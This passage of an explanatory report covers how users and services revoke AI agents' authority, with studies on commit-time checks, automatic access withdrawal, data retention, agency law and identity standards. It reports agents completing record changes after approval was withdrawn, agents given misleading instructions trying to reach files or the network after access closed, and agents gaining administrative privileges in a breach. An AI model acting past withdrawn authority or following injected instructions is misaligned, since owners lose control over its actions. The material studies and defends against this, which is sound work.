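| Cut and barrier, with a second process that had opened the records before the cut | 0 of 1 |

The action was already scheduled in every case, so the difference in outcomes came from the barrier. There were very few runs, but they tested fixed rules, so repeating identical runs would add little.

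The other cases covered problems such as missing barriers, messages in transit and an attempt to use Omar's grant alone for a job that required both grants. One case included an action accepted before the cut and another accepted between the cut and the barrier, and the system reached a quiescent verdict only after it had receipts for both actions. All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a second program with its own code and list of right answers gave the same results. The second program also rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified and then resealed so that their checksums matched.

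These results show that the software follows its rules in the situations Zhu and Wang chose, but not that the rules would work with a real mail provider. Every protected action in the tests was a harmless entry in a local record, and even the cases named after outside services never contacted them.

The proof covers more cases than the tests, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The list of services and message routes must be complete, and every protected action must pass through a barrier, which is complete mediation again. Services must keep durable records and report them honestly, and the system must track which grant each job depends on. If a service fails to report a job started by Ruth's helper, or somebody leaves a service off the list, the verdict could be wrong. Every provider in the chain would have to cooperate, including those Ruth has never heard of.

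Existing agent protocols provide only some of the necessary evidence. A server that acknowledges a cancellation under the Model Context Protocol or A2A would also have to show how the task ended, account for any agents it had started, and install a barrier. A queue or timer service would have to account for every accepted message and block new ones under the old grant. An expiry time can count as evidence only if the service enforces it and it covers any tokens or jobs derived from the original.

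Some services offer no reliable way to query, block or expire work. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can certify such a service from the outside, because a service with a hidden job can look exactly like one without. If Ruth's assistant made its reservation with such a service, the verdict would remain indeterminate no matter how long she waited.

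## Which actions can still be stopped after revocation, and which cannot be undone?

Whether revocation can stop an action depends on how far the action has got. Suppose Ruth's assistant is putting supplier B's price into the team's budget file, a change that requires her approval:

- 10:00:00. Ruth approves the change.
- 10:01:00. The assistant reads the file and prepares the new row.
- 10:03:00. The shared drive checks her approval and finds it valid.
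- 10:03:01. Ruth withdraws the approval.
- 10:03:02. The drive saves the new row.

Saving the row is the commit point. The drive's check would have caught the change if Ruth had withdrawn her approval at 10:02, but by 10:04 she could only have repaired the file. At 10:03:01 the file was still unchanged and the drive could still have rejected the change, but it had already finished checking her approval.

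### An approval that no longer holds

Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" failure. Many services guard against conflicting edits by numbering each version of a file and rejecting changes based on an old version. That doesn't prevent this failure, because the version number still matches when only the approval has changed. A separate service may hold the record of that approval.

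*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looked for related failures in security advisories for agent products. An advisory counted if it named a version with a fix and described a lasting action outside the scope of an approval or an operator's rule. Seventeen qualified, of which 13 were about OpenClaw, two about Cursor and two about Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro left out four more that were ambiguous.

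In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command with different arguments. This could happen even if nothing changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the product still relied on the approval after the facts had changed. For example, a product would run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

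Only one of those five closely resembles a revocation. In that case, an operator's policy became stricter while an action was waiting in a queue, and the action ran anyway. The advisories are therefore better evidence that approvals are imprecise than that products ignore revocation. They also can't show how common either problem is, because most concern a single product. Santos-Grueiro found a closer precedent outside AI, in a 2024 advisory for Jenkins, a tool for building software. A fault in Jenkins let users rerun a script that was no longer approved.

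LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents both still run an approved call without rechecking the approval or anything else that might have changed since it was given.

### Whether the agent notices

An agent that learns its approval has been withdrawn could stop on its own. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record or file. The instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, usually once the agent had prepared the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent then received no signal, was notified, or had a tool to check the current status.

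The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when the service itself had no protective check.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

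Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of the requests under its cyber security rules.

Many failures in the "no signal" column were unavoidable because the agent could not have learned that the approval was gone. But the agents' ordinary tools would have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen did worse partly because in 12 of its 15 failures it had requested the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

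A developer who watches only completion rates would miss these failures. In three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the customer's account. Four of the models still made the change in all 12 of their runs. The official scorer gave every run a perfect score because it checks only the final state of the database.

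When a model requests a change to a record, LangChain shows it the record's current state, waits for a person's approval, and then runs the change without giving the model another turn. Even an attentive model therefore can't react to anything that changes during the wait. In 23 runs where something did change, all 28 waiting writes went through without authority.

### Checking authority in the same step as the effect

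Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, requires the service to check authority and save the change in one indivisible step at the commit point, so it never relies on an outdated check. If Ruth withdraws her approval before that step, the drive rejects the change. If she withdraws it afterwards, she is too late to stop the change.

The check has five parts:

- The approval is still in force and covers this exact action.
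- The facts behind it, such as the version of the file, are still true.
- Any earlier step that the action depends on is complete.
- The request matches the approved target, operation and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that is making the request.

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose Ruth approved an edit to version 7 of the budget file, and a colleague's change then turned it into version 8. Omar approved the same edit to version 8 but later withdrew his approval. A careless check would ask whether any approval is in force, and Ruth's is. It would then ask whether any approval fits version 8, and Omar's does. The edit would go through although nobody currently approves it. In symbols, with J for an approval and c for a condition, the correct rule and the careless one differ only in their order:

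correct: ∃J ∀c (J meets c)

careless: ∀c ∃J (J meets c)

Santos-Grueiro found this mistake only in constructed cases, not in the advisories.

CommitGate, the program that applies the rule, collects signed evidence from the services involved and selects one approval that meets every condition. The service that saves the change then repeats the check as it saves. Three small test services were each tested on four authorized and four unauthorized cases. With no protection, they applied all 12 unauthorized changes, and with a final check of the resource, they still applied nine. When they ran the full check at the moment of saving, they applied none, with or without CommitGate, and every authorized change still went through. The protection therefore comes from running the check at that moment, and CommitGate mostly spares developers from writing the selection logic for each service. Khan's SoundGate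 runs its check just before a tool acts, which still leaves a short gap between the check and the action.

An indivisible step is harder to arrange when one company records the approval and another stores the file. In that case the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact action with a short expiry time, and the drive uses it up as it saves. But a reservation can outlive the approval behind it:

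longest delay = lifetime of the reservation + 2 × clock error

With a ten-second reservation, the drive could save the row almost ten seconds after Ruth withdrew her approval. Shorter reservations expire before some legitimate work is finished. In a test with 16 simultaneous workers on cloud machines, each changing a different record, about 3 to 5% of actions missed a 100-millisecond window, and almost none missed a 300-millisecond window. Santos-Grueiro notes that immediate revocation would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a commit that both services coordinate.

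CommitGate's check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that takes about 50 milliseconds. Its strictness may bother users more than the delay. All five models sometimes generated two edit requests for the same record in one message. The first edit changed the record's version number, so the approval for the second no longer applied. A person who had just approved both edits would have to approve the second one again.

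If a service refuses an action before its commit point, the agent can still try something else. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost their permission to publish to a live system without being told. When the service checked only the version, all 12 of their publications went through. When it also checked the permission, none went through, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent instead published to a separately approved test system, which the instructions had named as an alternative.

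The guarantee depends on complete mediation, a policy that lists every relevant fact, and honest evidence from each service. Computer-checked proofs establish the rule under those assumptions, but they don't cover the services' actual code. Most of the tasks were synthetic, and the protected services applied the same policy that Santos-Grueiro used for scoring, so the services' perfect record was expected.

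### Withdrawing access when a subtask ends

Commit-time authorization helps only if somebody withdraws the approval. Ruth is unlikely to remember, halfway through a busy week, that her assistant no longer needs the suppliers' folder. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws temporary access automatically. In the main example, an agent has to add a setting to one file and carry it through to another:

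1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests. A written task contract lists the second file as available on request.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO finds the matching rule and issues a handle, a temporary credential for that file.
3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of options.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

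Access ends when the surrounding software reports an event, such as a passed test, or when a person revokes it. A model can't extend its access by writing that the work isn't finished.

The central experiment compared PORTICO with a system that used the same contract and gave the same access at the same moments, but never withdrew it. Both completed all 10 runs and stayed within the contract. The agent then tried to reread a file after its access should have ended. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts, and the other system allowed all 10. The model was Qwen3-Coder 30B.

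The clean split was nearly inevitable, because revocation was the only difference between the systems, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks of reproducibility, not as independent samples. The useful finding is that the two systems looked identical until someone tested the old access. In six cases, a live model given a misleading instruction tried to change files, alter version control or contact the network after its access had closed. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other system allowed them all. A third system also blocked all six by refusing expired handles, although it still showed the agent a broad set of options, so refusing the old credential matters more than hiding it.

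Automatically withdrawing access makes agents less useful. In a set of 185 runs, many of which required temporary access, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. In a supplementary test on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with the system that never revoked access. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back. Somebody also has to write the contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes.

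PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests, so no action was under way when access closed. If several actions can run at once, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before each effect. Otherwise, an action it permitted earlier may still go through after access closes, which is the same gap as in the budget file.

### Undoing an action that has taken effect

After the commit point, Ruth needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. How much it can achieve depends on the kind of action:

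| Action | Stopping it before the commit point | Repairing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Remove it from the sending queue | Send a correction, though the recipient keeps the original |
| Card payment | Release the hold on the card | Obtain a refund |
| Room booking | Drop the provisional reservation | Cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Edit to a shared file | Refuse to save it | Restore an earlier version, if the drive keeps one |
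| Confidential file sent to an outsider | Block the message or upload | Ask the recipient to delete it |

Some "undo" features work by delaying the action. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, so a user who clicks it stops a message that hasn't left yet. A much longer delay wouldn't inconvenience Ruth for a budget summary that nobody will read before Thursday.

Atomix, a system that coordinates when an agent's prepared actions may go out, also relies on holding actions back. Santos-Grueiro's paper on commit-time authorization combines it with CommitGate in 20 runs, all of which met Atomix's own conditions for release. Ten runs checked only versions and similar facts about the resource, and all ten publications went out, six of them without authority. The other ten also checked authority, and the four authorized publications went out while the service refused the other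 six. Meeting Atomix's conditions therefore doesn't ensure that an action is still authorized. The tests cover release, not reversal, and the accompanying proofs leave out rollback across services and recovery after a crash, so they don't show that an agent could undo actions that have already gone out.

Compensation is difficult for several reasons. Restoring yesterday's version of the budget file would remove the assistant's row, along with any changes Omar has made since. If the software sends a refund twice, it creates a new problem. As with the forty wrong calendar entries, the repair may also need the access that Ruth has just revoked. For PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro recommends reopening access through a trusted event, such as a person's approval, or through a narrower request. For the calendar, that would mean approving only the deletion of those entries instead of reconnecting the assistant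 to everything.

No compensating action can restore secrecy. Once a supplier has read a competitor's quote, deleting the message doesn't change what the supplier knows.

### Copies in memory, logs and provider records

The agent may also keep what it has read. PORTICO can stop a model from rereading a file, but Santos-Grueiro points out that revocation doesn't change the model's memory. The file's name and any contents the model has already read may still be in the conversation. Ending the conversation helps only if the software hasn't saved that information for later conversations.

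Backups add another delay. A file that Ruth deletes from the shared drive may survive in last night's backup, and restoring the backup would bring it back.

The company that runs the model keeps its own records. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives the company's retention periods as of October 2025. When a user of an individual ChatGPT plan deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless the company has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu plans decide how long to keep conversations. OpenAI removes developers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and some business customers have an agreement that it never stores them.

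The legal exception mattered in 2025, when the New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over its use of their articles to train models and wanted evidence from users' conversations. In January, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused their request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users had deleted. On May 13, she noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so, and ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

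Wang declined to reconsider a few days later. District Judge Sidney Stein also refused on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Both concerns are reasonable, but users who had deleted chats for ordinary reasons could not change the outcome.

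The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers' use of OpenAI's models, but not Enterprise, Edu or customers with a zero-retention agreement. If Ruth had used a personal plan to compare her suppliers' quotes that June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep it. The order wouldn't have applied if she had used her company's Enterprise plan.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the parties negotiated the change and the court approved it on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from selected accounts. In its October update, OpenAI said it was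 still storing limited data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it was not giving the data to the Times or the court at that time.

Keeping a deleted chat is different from disclosing it. Wang separately ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and the law firm Anderson Kill notes that this sample excludes deleted and temporary chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs. These dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles.

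The publishers have since alleged, in a July 2026 request for sanctions, that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations, making them unsearchable (News Plaintiffs, 2026). This allegation is not a court finding. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of November 2, the case was still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide major issues without a trial.

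A user can't see any of this from the chat window, where a deletion request only starts a process that a court can interrupt.

### When someone else still relies on the agent

Ruth's revocation may also fail to cancel a promise. Suppose she has told her suppliers for months that they can settle orders with her assistant. She revokes its access at 10:10, but a message accepting supplier B's quote is already in the mail provider's queue and goes out at 10:12. Supplier B, unaware of the revocation, starts work.

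The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes actual authority from apparent (or ostensible) authority. Actual authority is what the principal, the person or company represented, has given. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led a third party to believe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that revocation ends actual authority but doesn't by itself end apparent authority. A principal who has presented an AI agent as authorized can therefore remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

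The rule is much older than software. Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had led a trader to believe that his wife could order goods for him. Her actual authority ended when he became insane, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. The court held the husband liable for the price.

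It is less certain how the rule applies to an AI agent, which Blycha and colleagues say is not an agent in law. A court might instead treat the assistant as a tool and its message as the company's own. That would hardly help Ruth, because supplier B would still have received an acceptance from her company's usual address. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, where in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case concerned wrong information, not revoked authority, but it suggests that a company can't easily disown its software's statements.

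Supplier B's position would be weaker if Ruth had never presented the assistant as able to place orders, if the message was so strange that a sensible supplier would have phoned her, or if she had told the supplier about the revocation before the message arrived. Withdrawing the assistant's token does not notify the supplier, because the supplier never sees the token.

Blycha and colleagues propose to close this gap with AULA, a system that registers AI agents and ties their authority to legal contracts. A revocation would go to the software of each company the agent deals with, and that software would then refuse the agent's requests. A company that hadn't received the revocation would stop relying on the agent's credential once the credential expired. The contract could also specify that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the system records it. Blycha and colleagues list empirical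 validation of AULA among the open questions. The contracts would bind only the parties that had agreed to them, and legislation would determine whether an entry in the register counted as notice to anyone else, such as a supplier who had never heard of the register.

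## Can users find and cut off every form of access an agent has?

Ruth revoked the assistant's access to her mail at 10:10, but it may have had other access. Suppose she had also let it use her browser, where she stays signed in to a supplier's ordering site, and a colleague had pasted a key for the company's sales database into its configuration file. Disconnecting her mail would leave the other two working, and no single screen would show her all three.

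### Where a user may have to act

| Place | What the user can end there | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own settings | Its listed connections and scheduled tasks | Keys and sessions that someone set up outside the product |
| Each connected account | The permissions that this provider has on record | Access to accounts with other providers |
| The browser | Signed-in sessions and the agent's extension | Sessions in other browsers or on the agent provider's computers |
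| The operating system | The program itself, and its permission to read folders or control the screen | Anything that runs elsewhere |
| Stored keys | Each key, at the service that issued it | Keys that nobody remembers |

If a connection appears in both the agent's settings and the connected account, it is safer to disconnect it from the account first, because the account provider controls the tokens. The disconnect button in the agent's settings works only if the agent's maker passes the request on to the provider. Similarly, deleting the database key from the configuration file doesn't end access if a copy exists, because the database will keep accepting the copy until somebody cancels the key there.

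### A new password may not remove an app

Changing the password, a common response to suspicious activity in an account, can fail to keep an attacker out. *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing*, a September 2026 warning from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), explains why. Attackers pose as officials, journalists or event organisers and send a link to a supposed shared file. The link leads to a genuine sign-in page, such as Microsoft's or Google's, and then to a request for permissions from an app the attackers control. If the target clicks "Allow", the app can read and send mail without the password. Multifactor authentication doesn't help, because the target completes it on the genuine page.

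According to IC3, the app's token keeps working "despite password changes", and the target has to remove the app in the account's security settings. The app never used the password, so changing it doesn't lock the app out. Even where a password change cancels the current token, as it can at Microsoft, the app may be able to get another.

The warning is about malicious apps, but Ruth's AI assistant holds the same kind of permission, so she shouldn't rely on a new password to disconnect it.

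### One connection, one application or one employee

A company's administrators have to decide how much access to cut off. Elastic's Agent Builder, which lets outside assistants search a company's data, offers two kinds of revocation. Revoking a connection ends one person's authorized session with one application. Other people can keep using the application, and that person can reconnect by authorizing it again. Revoking the client, which is the registered application, ends everyone's connections, and nobody can reconnect through it. The administrator first sees how many active connections this will affect and has to type the client's name to confirm.

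Revoking only Ruth's connection is therefore the right choice when she no longer needs the assistant. If the assistant itself has become dangerous, the administrator should revoke the client, because Omar would otherwise still be exposed.

Elastic also warns that removing a user from the identity provider, the system that handles a company's sign-ins, doesn't automatically revoke that user's connections. If Ruth left the company and the IT department closed her identity provider account, her assistant could stay connected to Elastic until somebody revoked the connection by hand. Revoked connections stay visible for 90 days unless an administrator deletes them, so the department can check that it revoked hers.

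### Keys that anyone can cancel

GitHub (2026) announced in March that anyone who finds an exposed GitHub token can submit it for revocation without signing in, even if the token belongs to someone else. GitHub accepts five types: two kinds of personal access token, tokens for OAuth apps, and access and refresh tokens for GitHub Apps. It revokes each valid token, records this in the owner's security log and emails the owner. It can't reactivate a revoked token.

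Strangers can revoke a credential through GitHub's service only if they already have the token, and they could do much worse with it than cancel it. Parecki's warning about attackers who lock people out is therefore less of a concern here. GitHub also limits the service to 60 requests an hour, with up to 1,000 tokens in each. A developer whose agent had exposed a folder of keys could cancel them all in one request.

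The interface can't help someone who doesn't know a key exists, and agents use many keys. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers for the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis counted servers, not users, so weighting servers by popularity could change the figures. People who use a server that relies on fixed keys or tokens may find no entry for it in a list of connected apps.

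Such keys also leak. The same paper cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the protocol, 2,117 of them valid.

### When the agent borrows the user's identity

The assistant places orders through the browser session Ruth opened on the ordering site, so the site treats them as hers. Signing out usually ends the session for both of them, but if the assistant still controls the browser when she signs in again, it regains access too.

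A key is harder to cancel when the agent shares it with other programs. If the finance team's nightly report uses the same database key as the agent, cancelling the key breaks the report too. An administrator who isn't sure what else depends on a key may put off cancelling it, which gives anyone who has hijacked the agent more time to access the data.

Services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, so investigators can't tell afterwards which of them acted. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation. South considers agents that operate a browser or a screen especially difficult, because they bypass the controls services have built for programs.

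Many agents are hard for websites to recognise, which makes it hard to treat them differently from human visitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, based on public information. Only seven published stable identifying details that a website could check. Six explicitly used browser identification like Chrome's and home or local network addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify that they came from that product.

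Some developers dispute that an agent should identify itself. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison has some force, since a person may ask an assistant to shop for them. But if the assistant identifies itself, a shop can stop accepting its orders and still serve the customer.

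### Giving the agent an identity of its own

South's remedy is delegation, in which the access token names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. A service can then record both names and refuse the agent's requests without refusing Ruth's. Existing OAuth extensions can express this, but services have to adopt them.

South describes giving an agent that works for one person an identity derived from that person's own session. An agent that runs a company process could have something closer to a service account, with details of its model and version attached. Neither approach fits an agent that a team shares. If one member is allowed to see the salary file and another is not, the agent needs to handle both sets of permissions in one conversation, and South finds no popular protocol for that.

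Companies such as Microsoft and Okta already sell identity systems for agents. South warns that these systems work together only to a limited extent. If an agent needed a separate identity in each, its owner would have to cut off access in more places.

A separate identity doesn't stop an attacker from copying the agent's credential. In 2025, malicious versions of a software package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. *Agent Authenticator* proposes to make such theft useless by keeping the keys in secure hardware:

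1. A program that runs separately from the agent creates a key in the hardware for one agent and one service.
2. Ruth uses her passkey, a sign-in key on her own device, to sign a mandate. It lists the actions the agent may take, those that need her fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. The service links the matching public key to her account as a credential that she can revoke separately.
4. When the agent needs access, the separate program checks the mandate and signs the request. The service checks both and issues a short-lived token that works only with that key.

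Ruth could then cut off one agent at one service and keep her own sign-in. An attacker who copied the agent's files would not get the key. A hijacked agent could still request anything the mandate permits, and the design doesn't cover an attacker with administrator control of the machine. For services that don't support the design, the separate program would obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model, but the token wouldn't be bound to the hardware.

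*Agent Authenticator* describes a design that has not been fully implemented, so it is not known how convenient it would be to use. Ruth would have to read and sign a mandate for each service that each agent uses, and people who approve a coding agent's requests by habit may not read mandates carefully either.

### Keeping a list of agents

These controls work only if somebody knows the agent exists. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agent identity, reports a specialist group's view that every non-human identity needs a named owner and an entry in an authoritative registry. The owner matters because a registry can show that an agent has access to a drive but not whether anyone still needs it to have that access.

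Block, a large payments company, uses much of this technology. Its production system gives each program a verifiable identity and combines it with OAuth, which shows that the approach can work inside one organisation. South points out that such systems depend on control of the computers where the programs run, so they don't naturally extend to a helper agent at another company.

Large organisations may not have a single list either. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents.

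South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent. After revocation, the agent may still be registered and on access lists, so somebody could issue it a new credential. Many companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts across services. A proposed extension would do the same for agents, giving them their own accounts, owners and group memberships. Deleting an agent once would then remove it from every participating service. But the colleague who pasted a database key into a file would have bypassed this system, so a company would also need to search for keys.

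### How many agents document a way to stop them

Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in the Index had a documented way to be paused or stopped. Four ran autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, an administrator can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so stopping one user's agent would stop everyone else's too. For five of the 30, users could not easily intervene once a task had begun.

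Users may also have trouble telling that they need to intervene. Twelve of the agents offered no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a usage limit.

The researchers read documentation and tried some demonstrations but didn't test the controls. A control listed as missing may therefore exist but be undocumented, and a documented button could still fail in the ways that Khan measured. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index describes products as of 31 December 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, and many have changed since. The count of 20 is about stopping an agent, not revoking its credentials, so it probably overstates how many products let a user withdraw access completely.

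In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer says many developers focus on the safety of the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. Tests of the model don't cover a stop button or a list of connections, because these are part of the agent product.

Surveys of organisations have measured the adoption of agents better than control over them. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, conducted in June and July 2025. It found that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues caution that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The figure also doesn't show how many of those organisations could list their agents or cut one off.

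### Adapt the existing standards or start again?

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues start with standards that companies already have, including OAuth and SCIM. They describe SCIM as a potential way to revoke an agent's identity across systems. They propose to build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide to it. The project would initially cover only agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, and might consider individuals' agents later. The first version could therefore help Ruth's employer, but not somebody using an assistant with a personal account.

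The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November. At that point the demonstration project was still only planned. NIST has published related work in the meantime:

- In August, Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST describes many of the challenges that commenters raised as ones that "have plagued identity management systems for decades".
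- In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They cover the issuing, checking and revoking of tokens for federal agencies and cloud providers, according to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.
- In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, turned to how such systems should be designed.

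NIST's cyber security centre (NCCoE) has also released a summary of the responses and now takes comments continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".

In the OpenID Foundation's paper, South agrees that existing standards are the right base but is more specific about where they fall short. South thinks OAuth works well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present. It works less well when agents cross company boundaries, continue for hours after the user has left, or pass authority to further agents. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved" and therefore recommends limiting the damage in advance, for instance by giving an agent a fixed number of operations. At five calls a second, a limit of 200 would end the assistant's access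 after 40 seconds, whether or not news of a revocation had arrived. But the limit would also interrupt long, legitimate jobs, and one of the 200 calls could still be harmful.

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*, doubt that gradual improvement will be enough. They expect trillions of agents, many of which will create helpers and hand them some of their privileges. If a helper misbehaves, they argue, its privileges must end instantly, and tokens that last for minutes or certificates that stay valid in a cache for hours are no longer acceptable. They compare three courses:

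- Upgrading today's internet address and certificate systems could bring updates everywhere in under a second, and would take 12 to 18 months.
- Switching to a new registry built for agents could bring updates within milliseconds, but would take three to five years.
- A hybrid would use central registries for critical agents and looser networks for the rest.

They expect some combination to win. The speeds they give are targets rather than measurements, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet established how quickly agents need to find and authenticate one another. Their main analogy is the move from dial-up internet to broadband, when engineers had to replace a telephone system built for voice calls. But they also describe how the web gained encryption about a decade after its creation without being replaced. That example favours upgrading, although the upgrade required new browsers and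 servers.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) takes a firmer position and calls for a purpose-built system. Its proposal includes a single layer to manage agents' sessions and enforce policy everywhere. In principle, Ruth could then revoke all of an agent's access in one place. But every service that holds her data would have to join, and until then she would have to check the new layer as well as all the old places.

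The case for adapting existing standards is stronger for the problems users have today. An identity provider could notify Elastic that an employee has left, and tool servers could replace fixed keys with OAuth, without any new architecture. The case for a new architecture is most convincing for chains of agents that cross several companies, which existing standards handle worst. Even there, a faster registry would help only if services checked it before acting.

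### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time, and Article 7(3) requires that withdrawing be as easy as giving consent. A company that lets users connect an assistant with one click but makes them file a support request to disconnect it would have trouble meeting that standard.

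The article applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal basis. The assistant's maker may rely on its contract with Ruth instead, even though the OAuth screen asks for her "consent". The right also covers only personal data and belongs to the person the data is about, so Ruth couldn't use it to protect a supplier's price list. The article sets no deadline for a mail service to start refusing a token, so the token could keep working for most of an hour after Ruth clicked an easy-to-use disconnect button. Withdrawing consent leaves earlier processing lawful, so it doesn't oblige anyone to reverse what the agent has already done.

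Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a stop button. Makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people in charge must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. South notes that people can't approve every action at the speed agents work, so a company has to meet the oversight duty in some other way, such as by setting fixed limits and requiring approval for risky actions.

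The 2024 text of the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 14 therefore has to check which timetable covers the system.

Most personal assistants would fall outside Article 14 anyway. A system sold to rank job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that reads mail and books meetings would not. The article also requires only a way to halt the system. A recruitment agent could stop safely and still leave valid tokens for the applicants' files, and the article doesn't require other companies' services to refuse those tokens.

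ABI Research's *License to Kill* describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which US House lawmakers announced on 23 July 2026. The proposal followed a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrative privileges. As a proposal, it places no duty on the makers of agents or the services that accept their tokens.
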